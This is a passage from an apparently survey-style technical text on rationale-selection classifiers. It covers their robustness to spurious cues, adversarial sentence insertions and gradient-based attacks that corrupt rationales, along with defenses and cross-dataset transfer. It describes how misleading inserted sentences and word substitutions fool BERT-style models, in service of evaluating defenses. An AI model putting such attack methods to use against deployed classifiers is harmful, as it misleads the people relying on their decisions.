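The Tokyo opening misleads a classifier because it correlates with the rating in the training reviews. But a sentence can also mislead a classifier when nothing like it appears in the training data. Suppose someone adds "My taxi was filthy" to a glowing restaurant review. No training review mentions a taxi, so the data contain no spurious correlation between taxis and ratings. The classifier has correctly learned that "filthy" goes with low ratings, and it may apply this to a sentence that isn't about the restaurant.

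When a shortcut is in the training data, the MMI criterion can reward the selector for choosing it. The taxi sentence was not in the training data, so the selector was neither rewarded nor penalized for choosing it. A selector that has learned to look for remarks about food should skip the taxi sentence, while one that looks for strong adjectives will probably select it. Comparing training environments doesn't help, because none of them contains the sentence.

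The prediction can still change even if the selector skips the inserted taxi sentence. That sentence might affect how the selector scores the original sentences, and so which ones it passes on as evidence.

### Five tasks and three kinds of insertion

Chen and colleagues trained models on unaltered texts from five datasets, then added a sentence to each test text without changing the right answer. In FEVER, the model judges whether a passage supports a claim, and in MultiRC, whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right. In SQuAD, it has to find the words in a passage that answer a question. In the other two datasets, it judges a beer's appearance or a hotel's cleanliness from reviews.

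The inserted text was a string of random words, a random sentence from Wikipedia, or a sentence designed to mislead. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married," the misleading sentence was "Jason Bourne was unmarried." For reviews, the sentence expressed the opposite opinion about something irrelevant, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive beer review.

The random words and Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only about one or two points, even for a full-context model, so there was little to protect against. The table shows the effect of the misleading sentences, averaged over insertion at the start and end. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for SQuAD, where F1 measures word overlap with the right answer.

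| Task | Share selected | Full-context BERT | Bottleneck model | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 40% of sentences | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 20% of sentences | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 70% of sentences | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer | 10% of words | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel | 15% of words | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

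Both selection models use one BERT as selector and another as predictor. The comparison therefore avoids the small-network problem that complicated the A2R results.

Both selection models lost fewer points than full-context BERT on every task except Hotel, but they did not always score higher on the attacked texts. On SQuAD, both ended up below full-context BERT because they had started 10 and 22 points lower. On MultiRC, all three models finished within 0.6 points of each other. SPECTRA also finished slightly below full-context BERT on FEVER, where the bottleneck model was 4.7 points ahead.

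Beer is the only task on which both selection models clearly did better than full-context BERT, and they did so by a wide margin. Adding one sentence about tea brought full-context BERT down to 59.5%, worse than always choosing the more common label (68.9%). SPECTRA lost only 5.7 points.

SQuAD is a poor test of the idea because the selector keeps 70% of the sentences. Even a selector that chose at random would include the inserted sentence most of the time. But a short rationale isn't enough for protection, because the models also selected little text on Hotel, where they did worst.

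### One adjective in a hotel review

The attack on hotel reviews added sentences such as "My car is dirty." The bottleneck model selected "dirty" or "clean" 98.5% of the time, and "old" or "new" 50% of the time. On beer reviews, it selected the adjective in "The tea is horrible" or "The tea is fabulous" only 20.5% of the time.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the hotel selector can't ignore adjectives related to its task. This makes sense, because "clean" and "dirty" are the words that should determine a cleanliness rating. The selector had learned to pick out these words, but apparently not to check what they described.

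Word choice may not be the whole explanation, though, because the beer selector was also fairly resistant to words that suited its task. Chen and colleagues added sentences like "The carpet looks really ugly" to beer reviews, using an adjective that does relate to appearance. The bottleneck model's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 83.1%, nearly twice the drop caused by the tea sentences. Full-context BERT did much worse, falling to 61.6%.

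The usual measures of rationale quality barely reflected the problem on Hotel. The bottleneck model's overlap with the gold rationales fell only from 23.5 to 22.6, and its attack capture rate was 18.4%. A selector that picked only "dirty" from "My car is dirty" every time would have a capture rate of about 20%, since the sentence has four words, or five tokens if the full stop counts. The selector probably kept most of its usual words and added "dirty", which was enough to do the damage.

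Selecting individual words may have made this worse. When a selector passes "dirty" to the predictor without "car," the predictor can't tell that "dirty" doesn't describe the room. A sentence selector would have to pass both words. It might still choose the wrong sentence, but the predictor would have a chance to discount it. Chen and colleagues didn't test sentence selection on reviews.

### The position of the inserted sentence

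On SQuAD, the bottleneck model's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the inserted sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. The average of 56.5 in the table therefore combines a large drop with a fairly small one.

Chen and colleagues suspect the selectors picked up a position bias from the training data, as full-context models are known to do. If the evidence is often near the start of a passage, a selector can learn to favor early sentences whatever they contain. That would itself be a shortcut, since a sentence's position doesn't determine whether it answers the question. An attacker could exploit it by inserting a sentence in a position the selector favors.

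The attack capture rate on FEVER and MultiRC also fell as the inserted sentence moved toward the end. The effect on accuracy is less clear. Chen and colleagues report that insertion at the beginning was more harmful on FEVER too, but they also give the bottleneck model's accuracy there as 83.0%, slightly above its 82.6% average across both positions.

### Finding the evidence and skipping the insertion

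Chen and colleagues divided the FEVER results by what the selector had chosen, to see where the robustness comes from. They did this for the bottleneck model and for a guided version also trained on human rationales. The inserted sentence came first in every passage.

| Selected text | Bottleneck: share of cases | Bottleneck: accuracy | Guided: share of cases | Guided: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
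| Evidence only | 32% | 91.1% | 11% | 92.4% |
| Evidence and insertion | 34% | 83.3% | 77% | 85.5% |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7% | under 1% | 68.0% |
| Insertion only | 22% | 73.6% | 12% | 74.1% |

The bottleneck model scored fairly well under attack even though it selected the inserted sentence in 56% of cases.

Missing the evidence seems to reduce accuracy more than including the insertion. Compared with the first row, accuracy was 7.8 points lower when the model selected both the evidence and the insertion, and 13.4 points lower when it selected neither. But the rows contain different passages, and the selector may miss the evidence mostly in difficult ones, where the predictor would be less accurate anyway.

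### Why human guidance also attracted the insertion

On FEVER, human guidance raised how often the selector found the evidence from 66% to 88%. It also raised how often the selector picked the inserted sentence, from 56% to 88%. Both rates also rose on MultiRC.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) offer a convincing explanation in *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*. For these tasks, annotators mark the part of the passage that bears on the claim or question. An attacker creates the inserted sentence by altering that claim or question, so it resembles the marked text. A selector can do well on the annotated training texts by picking whatever looks most like the claim or question, because those texts contain no fake evidence from which it could learn to tell the difference.

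The table compares the bottleneck model with and without guidance.

| Task | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

The guided model lost more points on all three tasks, mainly because it scored higher on normal texts. Under attack, the guided and unguided versions had almost the same scores. For SQuAD, which has no human rationales, Chen and colleagues used the sentence containing the right answer as guidance.

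Guidance didn't make full-context BERT more robust either. It raised the model's FEVER accuracy on unaltered texts from 90.7% to 91.9%, but accuracy under attack was 77.1% with guidance and 77.9% without it.

### Practicing on random sentences

A selector that has never had to skip anything can be trained to do so. In augmented rationale training, Chen and colleagues insert two random Wikipedia sentences at random positions in each training passage. An extra loss term penalizes the selector for choosing them. This requires no knowledge of the attack and no human annotation, since the positions of the added sentences are already known.

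| Model | FEVER: without practice | FEVER: with practice | MultiRC: without practice | MultiRC: with practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 87.8 → 82.6 | 87.6 → 87.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 65.8 → 65.5 |
| Guided bottleneck | 90.2 → 81.4 | 90.0 → 86.1 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 70.3 → 65.7 |
| Guided full-context | 91.9 → 77.1 | 91.8 → 78.7 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 69.3 → 64.8 |

When misleading text was also added during training, the bottleneck model lost only 0.6 points of accuracy on FEVER, compared with 5.2 when the text was added only at test time. The largest change was for the guided bottleneck model on FEVER, whose accuracy loss shrank by 4.9 points. Accuracy on unaltered FEVER passages hardly changed.

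The full-context model benefited much less, gaining 1.6 points under attack on FEVER. It also learned which sentences to mark as irrelevant, but its prediction still used the whole passage. In the bottleneck model, better selection directly changes the predictor's input.

The models' selections confirm that this is what changed. On FEVER, the bottleneck model chose the misleading sentence in 9% of cases, down from 56%, and the guided version chose it in 30%, down from 88%. Neither model became worse at finding the evidence.

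Training on random sentences works surprisingly well, given that they caused almost no harm when Chen and colleagues used them as attacks. Perhaps the selector learned to recognize sentences that don't fit their surroundings. "Jason Bourne was unmarried" is as out of place in an article about Jennifer Lopez as a sentence about a video game would be. If so, an attacker could get around the defense by writing a sentence that fits the passage. The experiments didn't include such an attack, and they didn't test the defense on hotel reviews, where the models most needed improvement.

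### Training the selector on the attack itself

Zhang and colleagues assume that the developer knows what kind of attack to expect. Their attack program replaces names and numbers in the claim or question with similar ones, and adjectives and nouns with their opposites. It then turns the result into a statement and inserts it at a random position. For example, "FC Bayern Munich was founded in 2000" becomes "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998."

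The standard defense is data augmentation, which adds attacked copies of the training texts with their original labels. The model then has to work out for itself that the inserted sentences are irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues instead use a selector and tell it which words to drop. With $R$ as a target mask that has a 0 for every attack word and a 1 for every other word, the model minimizes

$$\ell(Y, \hat{y}) + \lambda_1\, \ell(R, M) + \lambda_2 \lVert M \rVert.$$

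The first term is the usual prediction loss. The second penalizes differences between the selector's mask $M$ and the target, and the third can discourage long selections. The predictor always receives the claim or question in full.

The table shows scores on clean texts, then on attacked texts. The attacks on SQuAD are sentences that human workers rewrote, so they differ somewhat from the automatically generated ones used in training. "Tenfold" means ten attacked copies of each training text instead of one.

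| Network and task | No defense | Augmentation | Tenfold augmentation | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MultiRC | 68.6 → 62.6 | 67.3 → 61.6 | 66.2 → 65.9 | 69.6 → 66.2 |
| BERT, FEVER | 88.2 → 78.9 | 88.5 → 84.8 | 86.3 → 84.5 | 87.1 → 87.7 |
| BERT, SQuAD | 86.4 → 62.8 | 86.0 → 80.4 | 82.2 → 78.0 | 86.5 → 83.1 |
| RoBERTa, MultiRC | 82.6 → 76.5 | 84.4 → 82.9 | 83.5 → 82.1 | 85.2 → 85.1 |
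| RoBERTa, FEVER | 93.5 → 83.0 | 93.2 → 92.7 | 93.5 → 93.2 | 93.4 → 93.4 |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD | 93.2 → 81.0 | 92.9 → 90.4 | 89.9 → 86.9 | 93.3 → 91.4 |

The trained selector had the best score under attack in all six settings. On average, it scored about 10 points higher than the model with no defense. Ordinary augmentation accounts for 8 of those points, so most of the benefit comes from training on examples of the attack. Explicitly dropping the added words contributes a little over 2 points.

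That extra gain is consistent, but each result comes from a single training run, and the selector model has about twice as many parameters as the ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues also compared their best selection model with the best augmented model on MultiRC and FEVER. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons, but not for RoBERTa on FEVER. These tests don't account for variation between training runs.

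Rationale selection without training on attacks didn't help on SQuAD. A selector model trained this way scored 62.0 on the rewritten attacks, compared with 62.8 for ordinary BERT.

On FEVER and MultiRC, the trained selector let through at most 6% of the attack words. On SQuAD's rewritten attacks, it let through 28% with BERT and 16% with RoBERTa. In every setting, it kept at least 95% of the other words. It therefore works more like a filter for attack text than like the selectors in earlier sections. A reader learns little from a rationale that contains nearly the whole passage, and a shortcut in the original text would also get through.

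Augmentation can also introduce a new shortcut. On automatically attacked SQuAD passages, BERT with augmentation scored 93.3, well above its 86.0 on clean passages. The attack makes a fake answer by altering the real one, for example by turning "Dallas Cowboys" into "Michigan Vikings." Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fake answer gives the model a clue to what the real one looks like. The trained selector scored 88.3 on these passages, so it seems to have used the clue much less. It scored higher than BERT with augmentation on the rewritten attacks.

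Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one type of attack, which they knew in advance. Training with random sentences requires less knowledge of the attack and gave a similar result on FEVER, with 87.0% accuracy under attack compared with 87.7% here. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the attacks and the amount of training data differ.

### Human rationales add little to this defense

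Zhang and colleagues also trained selectors to imitate human rationales. When trained without attacked examples, these selectors kept 60% to 92% of the attack words but only 8% to 18% of the other words. Accuracy under attack was still higher than for the model with no defense in two of four settings, and lower in the other two.

They then combined human rationales with attacked training examples. The table shows accuracy under attack.

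| Network and task | Target: drop attack words | Target: match human rationale |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, MultiRC | 66.2% | 69.4% |
| BERT, FEVER | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| RoBERTa, MultiRC | 85.1% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 93.4% | 93.4% |

Human rationales helped in one case, hurt in another and made almost no difference on FEVER. Their main benefit was to reduce the selection from nearly all of the original text to 14–24% of it.

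A short selection can leave out something important, though. In one MultiRC passage, all five of Susan's friends came to her party, and she sent each of them a thank-you card. The question asks how many cards she sent, and the proposed answer is "5". The attack added "6 thank-you cards did Helen send." The selector trained on human rationales left out the attack but also dropped the number of friends, so the predictor wrongly rejected the answer. For BERT on MultiRC, this selector kept 57.6% of the words in the human rationales, while the one trained only to drop attack words kept 98.6%.

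Results from other ways of using human rationales are mixed too. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four language models of similar size to pay more attention to the words that annotators had marked. The effect depended on the task and the model. They found no reliable connection between how much the rationales helped and whether they contained enough information to predict the label on their own. Their review of earlier work includes both improvements and failures.

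Human rationales may also be less uniquely useful for training than they seem. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) compared training on human rationales with training on additional medical reports. Both led models to highlight human-like evidence to a statistically similar degree. This comparison measured how plausible the explanations look and didn't test robustness.

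### Replacing words instead of adding them

An attacker can also change the evidence itself, for example by replacing "superb" with a rarer synonym. Selection offers no obvious protection against this, because a good selector has to keep the sentence that the attacker changed.

*Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) tested a model called AT-BMC against three such attacks. AT-BMC learns to classify a text and mark its rationale at the same time, but it uses the full text to classify. Its training also includes copies of texts with different names, places and numbers outside the human rationale, as well as small changes to the values that represent each word inside the network.

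Ordinary BERT correctly classified 1, 9 and 3 of 100 movie reviews under the three attacks. An earlier model, trained on human rationales but not on attacks, classified 9, 31 and 4 correctly, and AT-BMC classified 22, 38 and 38 correctly. Human rationales may therefore help against some word replacements, although BERT and the earlier model also differ in other ways. Li and colleagues credit AT-BMC's improvement mainly to its training on altered inputs.

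Their headline result is that one attack succeeded 97% of the time against ordinary BERT but only 27% of the time against AT-BMC. That comparison is hard to trust. AT-BMC classified 38 of the 100 reviews correctly under attack, so a 27% success rate implies that it had only 52 right before the attack. The same calculation gives 90 for ordinary BERT. AT-BMC's reported accuracy on the whole test set is 94%, so either the sample was unusual or something went wrong in the evaluation. AT-BMC still leads on the number of correct answers under attack, which is a safer basis for comparison.

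### Attacks that spoil the rationale

In all these experiments, the attacker wants a wrong prediction. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who tries to ruin the rationale without changing the prediction. In one beer review, inserting the words "yet coincidentally first as given" made the selector choose obviously irrelevant text, although the prediction stayed correct. A person who relied on the rationale to check the decision would have reason to distrust it.

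Zhang and colleagues found this weakness in all five types of selection model they tested. After the attack, the selectors tended to choose punctuation, meaningless words or the inserted text. Replacing a small recurrent network with BERT didn't prevent this, and neither did training on human rationales. Training that makes predictions more robust didn't reliably make the rationales more robust.

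Stable accuracy under attack is weak evidence that the selector skipped the inserted text. The predictor may reach the right label from the few useful words that remain in the selection, or the selector may be signaling the label through its choice of words. Checking the selected words would show whether they include inserted text, but not which explanation is right.

This attacker is more powerful than the one in Chen and colleagues' experiments because it has access to the model's weights and uses gradients to search for the most effective words. Chen and colleagues excluded gradient-based attacks because they expected strong ones to break every model they were comparing. Keeping the weights secret is only a partial defense, since words that Zhang and colleagues found by attacking one model also disrupted others, to a lesser degree.

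## Does the protection carry over to other datasets?

Suppose a selector trained on Yelp reviews has learned to skip "I wrote this review in Tokyo." The claim that this protection carries over to other datasets could mean three different things:

- Developers train the same kind of model again, on hotel reviews with the same kind of cue, and the new model skips the cue too.
- The model trained on Yelp reviews keeps its accuracy on movie reviews without further training.
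- The model trained on Yelp reviews resists a misleading cue that was not in its training data, such as "My taxi was filthy."

Accuracy on a new dataset doesn't reliably show whether a model uses a shortcut. A model trained on food reviews can stay accurate on movie reviews because its shortcut also works there. It can also lose accuracy without using any shortcut, because people praise food and movies in different words.

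### Training again on a second dataset

The best evidence for the first claim comes from Zhou and colleagues, who trained A2R separately on Yelp and Go Emotions and found almost no gap for city and country names on either. A2R's weakness on writing style also carried over, with large gaps on both datasets.

The protection doesn't always carry over, even between similar datasets. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the same model design largely withstood an irrelevant sentence in beer reviews but not in hotel reviews.

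*Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) tests an approach between retraining a model and reusing it unchanged. It transfers from three beer-review tasks to hotel reviews, training on 200 annotated examples for the new task. A developer with no annotations for the new dataset couldn't use this approach.

### Testing trained models on other reviews

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested the second claim directly. They used two groups of three datasets. The first group has SST (single sentences from movie reviews), IMDB (whole movie reviews) and Yelp, all labeled positive or negative. The second has Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry items and musical instruments, labeled negative, neutral or positive. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it unchanged on the other two in its group, which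 gives twelve pairs of training and test datasets.

One of their select-then-predict models was HardKuma, with a small recurrent network. The other was FRESH, a method from *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), which works in three steps:

1. An ordinary BERT classifier learns from the full texts.
2. An attribution method scores how much each word contributed to that classifier's prediction, and FRESH keeps a preset share of the words with the highest scores.
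3. A second BERT learns to predict the label from those words alone.

FRESH trains its selector and predictor separately, so they can't interlock. But if the first BERT relies on a shortcut, the attribution method will tend to select that shortcut.

The table gives macro F1 in percent, averaged over five runs. The first number in each cell is for the training dataset's own test set. The FRESH column uses attention weights scaled by their gradients, which was usually the best of five attribution methods.

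| Trained on | Tested on | Full-context recurrent network | HardKuma | Full-context BERT | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST / IMDB / Yelp | 81.7 / 71.9 / 68.7 | 77.6 / 65.7 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 84.3 / 87.9 | 87.7 / 81.8 / 88.1 |
| IMDB | IMDB / SST / Yelp | 87.4 / 77.5 / 41.0 | 82.0 / 73.6 / 47.2 | 91.1 / 85.8 / 91.0 | 87.9 / 80.9 / 87.8 |
| Yelp | Yelp / SST / IMDB | 96.0 / 80.4 / 84.5 | 92.4 / 72.4 / 73.3 | 96.9 / 86.8 / 88.6 | 94.0 / 59.3 / 78.0 |
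| Music | Music / instruments / pantry | 67.6 / 54.2 / 55.3 | 66.8 / 53.3 / 54.7 | 70.6 / 61.2 / 64.6 | 66.1 / 58.0 / 59.1 |
| Pantry | Pantry / music / instruments | 67.9 / 50.9 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 51.0 / 57.4 | 70.2 / 59.5 / 64.5 | 67.3 / 57.7 / 63.8 |
| Instruments | Instruments / music / pantry | 67.2 / 54.3 / 61.1 | 66.7 / 53.7 / 59.5 | 71.5 / 61.3 / 68.2 | 69.8 / 60.0 / 64.5 |

HardKuma's score on the new dataset did not differ significantly from its full-context counterpart's in nine of the twelve dataset pairs, and FRESH's did not differ significantly in five. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that select-then-predict models perform surprisingly well on new datasets. But a difference can fail to reach significance simply because scores vary widely between runs. In one of HardKuma's nine pairs, SST to IMDB, it scored 6.2 points lower than the full-context network, with a standard deviation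 of 15.1 points between runs.

The drop in each model's score on a new dataset is more informative about protection against shortcuts. Averaged over the twelve pairs, HardKuma dropped 14.6 points and its full-context counterpart 15.0, while FRESH dropped 8.9 and full-context BERT 6.4. Neither selection model had a clearly smaller drop than its full-context counterpart. Both should have if shortcuts had caused much of the full-context models' drop and selection had removed those shortcuts. This is only weak evidence against protection, because the experiment doesn't identify any shortcuts in these datasets, and most of the drop may have other causes.

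### Rationale length and vocabulary

FRESH's extra loss comes entirely from the models trained on Yelp, which scored 27.5 points below full-context BERT on SST and 10.6 points below on IMDB. On the other ten pairs, FRESH was 2.7 points behind on average, about the same as on its own datasets.

Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that HardKuma models learn more that is specific to Yelp because its training set is large, at 476,000 reviews. For FRESH, the length of the rationales may also matter. FRESH kept 10% of each Yelp review, 20% of each SST sentence and 2% of each IMDB review, which at the average text lengths is about 15, three and five words. When FRESH was tested on another dataset, it used that dataset's percentage. A predictor trained on about 15 words per Yelp review therefore received only about three per SST sentence. When FRESH was trained on SST and tested on Yelp, so that the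 predictor received more words than in training, it did as well as full-context BERT.

HardKuma doesn't use a preset share, but its selections also depended on the training data. It kept 57% of an SST sentence when trained on SST, but 14%, or about two words, when trained on Yelp. Selection length can't fully explain the lower scores on other datasets, though, because on IMDB the Yelp-trained HardKuma selected about twelve words, much as it did on Yelp, and still scored 11 points below the full-context network.

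*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) still trains its selector to aim for a preset share of the text. A share that suits long restaurant reviews may be far too small for single sentences.

The selected words can also be wrong for the new dataset. In one sentence about a movie, a BERT model trained on Yelp gave most weight to "behavior," while models trained on movie reviews focused on "funny." In a pantry review, the model trained on pantry items picked out "delicious," while the two trained on music-related products relied on more general words such as "good." These are single examples, but they show why selection could make transfer harder. If the selector misses an unfamiliar opinion word, the predictor never receives it, whereas a full-context model still has the word in its input.

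Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared how models trained on different datasets ranked the words in the same text. Attribution methods whose rankings agreed more across models gave worse FRESH scores, and they interpret low agreement as a sign of less reliance on spurious correlations. That seems doubtful, because rankings could also agree if they reflect properties of the words that training barely changes, which would make them poor at identifying the evidence.

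Short texts limit the protection more than they limit accuracy. HardKuma's accuracy stayed within two points of the full-context network's on all six Amazon pairs, where reviews average between 24 and 66 words. But a selector that keeps more than half of a 17-word sentence excludes very little. The share of words selected on SST also had a standard deviation of 26 points between runs, so some runs probably kept most of the sentence.

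### Explanation scores can rise on unfamiliar text

Developers without annotations for a new dataset might judge rationales by two automatic measures. Let $p(\hat{y} \mid x)$ be the model's probability for its predicted label given the full text $x$, and let $R$ be the rationale. Before rescaling, the measures are

$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \max\left(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid R)\right),$$

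$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \max\left(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus R)\right),$$

where $x \setminus R$ is the text without the rationale. If the probability is 0.9 with the full text, 0.8 with the rationale alone and 0.3 without it, sufficiency is 0.9 and comprehensiveness is 0.6. Higher scores should mean that the rationale contains the words the prediction depends on.

Chrysostomou and Aletras calculated sufficiency and comprehensiveness for full-context BERT models and found that both scores often rose on unfamiliar datasets. For BERT trained on Yelp, the rescaled sufficiency of the scaled-attention rationales was 0.32 on Yelp and 0.45 on SST. But the score for randomly chosen words rose even more, from 0.23 to 0.41, so the advantage over random selection fell from 0.09 to 0.04. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend always reporting the random baseline and trusting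 an attribution method only if it scores better than that baseline.

The measures also didn't reliably show which attribution method would work best in FRESH. Across 18 combinations of training and test data, only four correlations between either measure and FRESH's macro F1 were statistically significant. Each correlation covers only a few attribution methods, so the test could detect only very strong relationships. Still, a high sufficiency score on a new dataset is not a good reason to trust the selector there.

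### Guiding a full-context model with human rationales

Human rationales might teach a model which kinds of words matter beyond one dataset. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) studied this with full-context models. During training, they penalized differences between the words an attribution method marked as important and the words people had marked. They trained sentiment models on SST and tested them on Amazon, Yelp and a set of long movie reviews. They also trained models on e-SNLI, which adds human explanations to the SNLI sentence pairs, and tested them on MNLI.

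The table gives accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for the sentence pairs, in percent. "Absolute error" penalizes every difference from the human marks in proportion to its size. "Order" only requires marked words to score above unmarked ones.

| Guidance | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
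| Gradients, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Gradients, order | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |

All four models were about equally accurate on SST, but their results on the other datasets varied widely. The order penalty gave the best score on MNLI but reduced accuracy on all three unfamiliar sentiment datasets. Some of the gains are uncertain, because the unguided model's accuracy on Movies had a standard deviation of 6.8 points over three runs, which is larger than the improvement from either form of absolute-error guidance.

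General lists of sentiment words worked almost as well as annotations of individual SST sentences. With gradients and absolute error, the lists gave 92.0% on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on Movies. This fits the vocabulary problem, because words like "excellent" are useful in any kind of review.

Joshi and colleagues also used contrast sets, in which people edit test examples to change their meaning. A model passes a set only if it correctly classifies the original example and all its edited versions. With gradients and absolute error, guidance raised the pass rate from 73.9% to 81.5% on IMDB reviews, but only from 16.8% to 17.5% on sentence pairs. Contrast sets can expose shortcuts that nobody has identified, so they come closer than ordinary transfer tests to measuring protection.

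These models read the whole text, so any improvement comes from changing what they learn rather than from excluding any of the text. The same limitation applies to *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025), a large transfer study of models that write explanations for their answers to sentence-pair tasks.

### Fact checking

In a fact-checking model, the selector often chooses sentences only from the passage, and the predictor receives the full claim. A shortcut in the claim therefore reaches the predictor whatever the selector does.

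FEVER has such a shortcut, since claims containing a negating word such as "not," "never" or "failed" are usually refuted. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) groups FEVER examples by label and by whether the claim contains negation. Models often misclassify true claims with negation, which are a minority group. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) kept FEVER claims fixed and swapped the evidence. Classifiers that could use the claim text were more accurate overall than those limited to the evidence, but their predictions changed less readily with the new evidence. Better sentence selection would not remove this problem.

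The ability to find evidence seems to transfer to some extent. *CURATOR* (2026) selects evidence for language models that answer from retrieved documents. Its selector found a larger share of the annotated evidence than the comparison methods did in fact checking, financial reports and legal contracts, although it was not trained on any of them. These tests measure how well the selector finds the right material, but they don't test whether it rejects a misleading cue.

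Evidence that is spread over several sentences is harder to select. If a selector finds each of three necessary sentences 90% of the time, independently, it finds all three in only 73% of texts. *CURATOR* therefore also reports how often the complete set is selected. Many fact-checking datasets rarely test whether a selector can find evidence spread over several sentences. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) examined about 24,100 reasoning traces, the written steps for checking a claim, and found that most of the reasoning consisted of locating and matching a relevant passage, while combining several pieces of information was much less common. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) reports that some later systems for scientific fact checking added the full document to improve robustness and transfer.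 Doing so restores some or all of the text that selection was supposed to exclude as protection against shortcuts.

### Cues that the model has not met

An unfamiliar cue, such as the taxi sentence, can mislead a model by resembling real evidence. Chen and colleagues tested this by inserting text only at test time, and how well the selector resisted the text depended heavily on the task and wording. INVRAT's reversed test sets don't cover this case, because they change only the strength of a cue that was already in the training data.

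A method can affect natural shortcuts that its developers didn't target. In the toxic-tweet experiments by Chuang and colleagues, training with dialect environments also reduced the bias against identity terms, but training with word-list environments made the dialect bias worse.

None of these experiments trains a select-then-predict model on one dataset and tests it on another in which a known shortcut from training is reversed. Such an experiment would test both accuracy on a new dataset and protection against the shortcut. For example, a developer could train A2R on Yelp reviews with city names planted according to rating, then test it on Amazon reviews with the same names planted in reviews of the opposite rating.

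### Which datasets the evidence comes from

The table lists the main experiments in which a model that selects words or sentences faced a known misleading cue.

| Model | Texts | Misleading cue | Source of the cue | Cue at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2R | Beer reviews | Punctuation | Planted | Not reversed |
| CR | Beer reviews | Punctuation | Planted | Removed |
| INVRAT | Movie reviews | Punctuation | Planted | Reversed |
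| A2R and CR | Yelp, Go Emotions, beer comments | Seven types | Planted | Reversed |
| Bottleneck model and SPECTRA | Fact checking, question answering, beer and hotel reviews | Inserted sentence | Planted | New |
| Selector trained on attacks | Fact checking, question answering | Inserted sentence | Planted | Similar to training |
| INVRAT, MCD and MRD | Beer reviews | Ratings for other aspects | Natural | Weaker or unchanged |
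| INVRAT | Tweets | Identity terms, swear words, dialect | Natural | Unchanged, with errors counted by group |
| SPECTRA's word aligner | Sentence pairs | Word overlap | Natural | Misleading in half the test |

Six of the nine rows use planted cues, and five of those six include beer or movie reviews. Recent work on selection still relies on similar data. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) trains small selection models to imitate larger ones, and its only text dataset is IMDB.

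The tweets are the only case in the table with natural shortcuts and an ordinary test set divided into groups, but a word list and an automatic dialect classifier assigned those groups. The toxicity labels may also be biased. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that relabeling biased data worked better than debiasing a model trained on it. If annotators wrongly marked harmless tweets in African American English as toxic, a test set labeled the same way would count a model's correct predictions on those tweets as errors.

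Larger benchmarks with group labels exist. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes two that are common in work on full-context models. CivilComments contains online comments labeled toxic or not toxic. Its 16 overlapping groups are based on the label and which of eight identities a comment mentions. MNLI's groups depend on the label and on whether the second sentence contains "nobody," "no," "never" or "nothing." *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses both datasets, also for a full-context method. None of the experiments in the table uses these groups.

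Such tests would probably be harder for a selector than tests with planted cues. A planted sentence like "I wrote this review in Tokyo" can be removed without changing what the review says about the food. "Never" is a shortcut when a model treats it as proof of a contradiction, but it is also part of the sentence's meaning, so a selector that dropped it could turn a contradiction into an agreement. Identity terms raise the same problem, since a comment may be hateful because of the group it attacks.

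A convincing test would also need many training runs. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) studied models that write explanations and required more than 700 trained models, largely because robustness varied so much between random starts. HardKuma's results suggest that selection models can be just as unstable.

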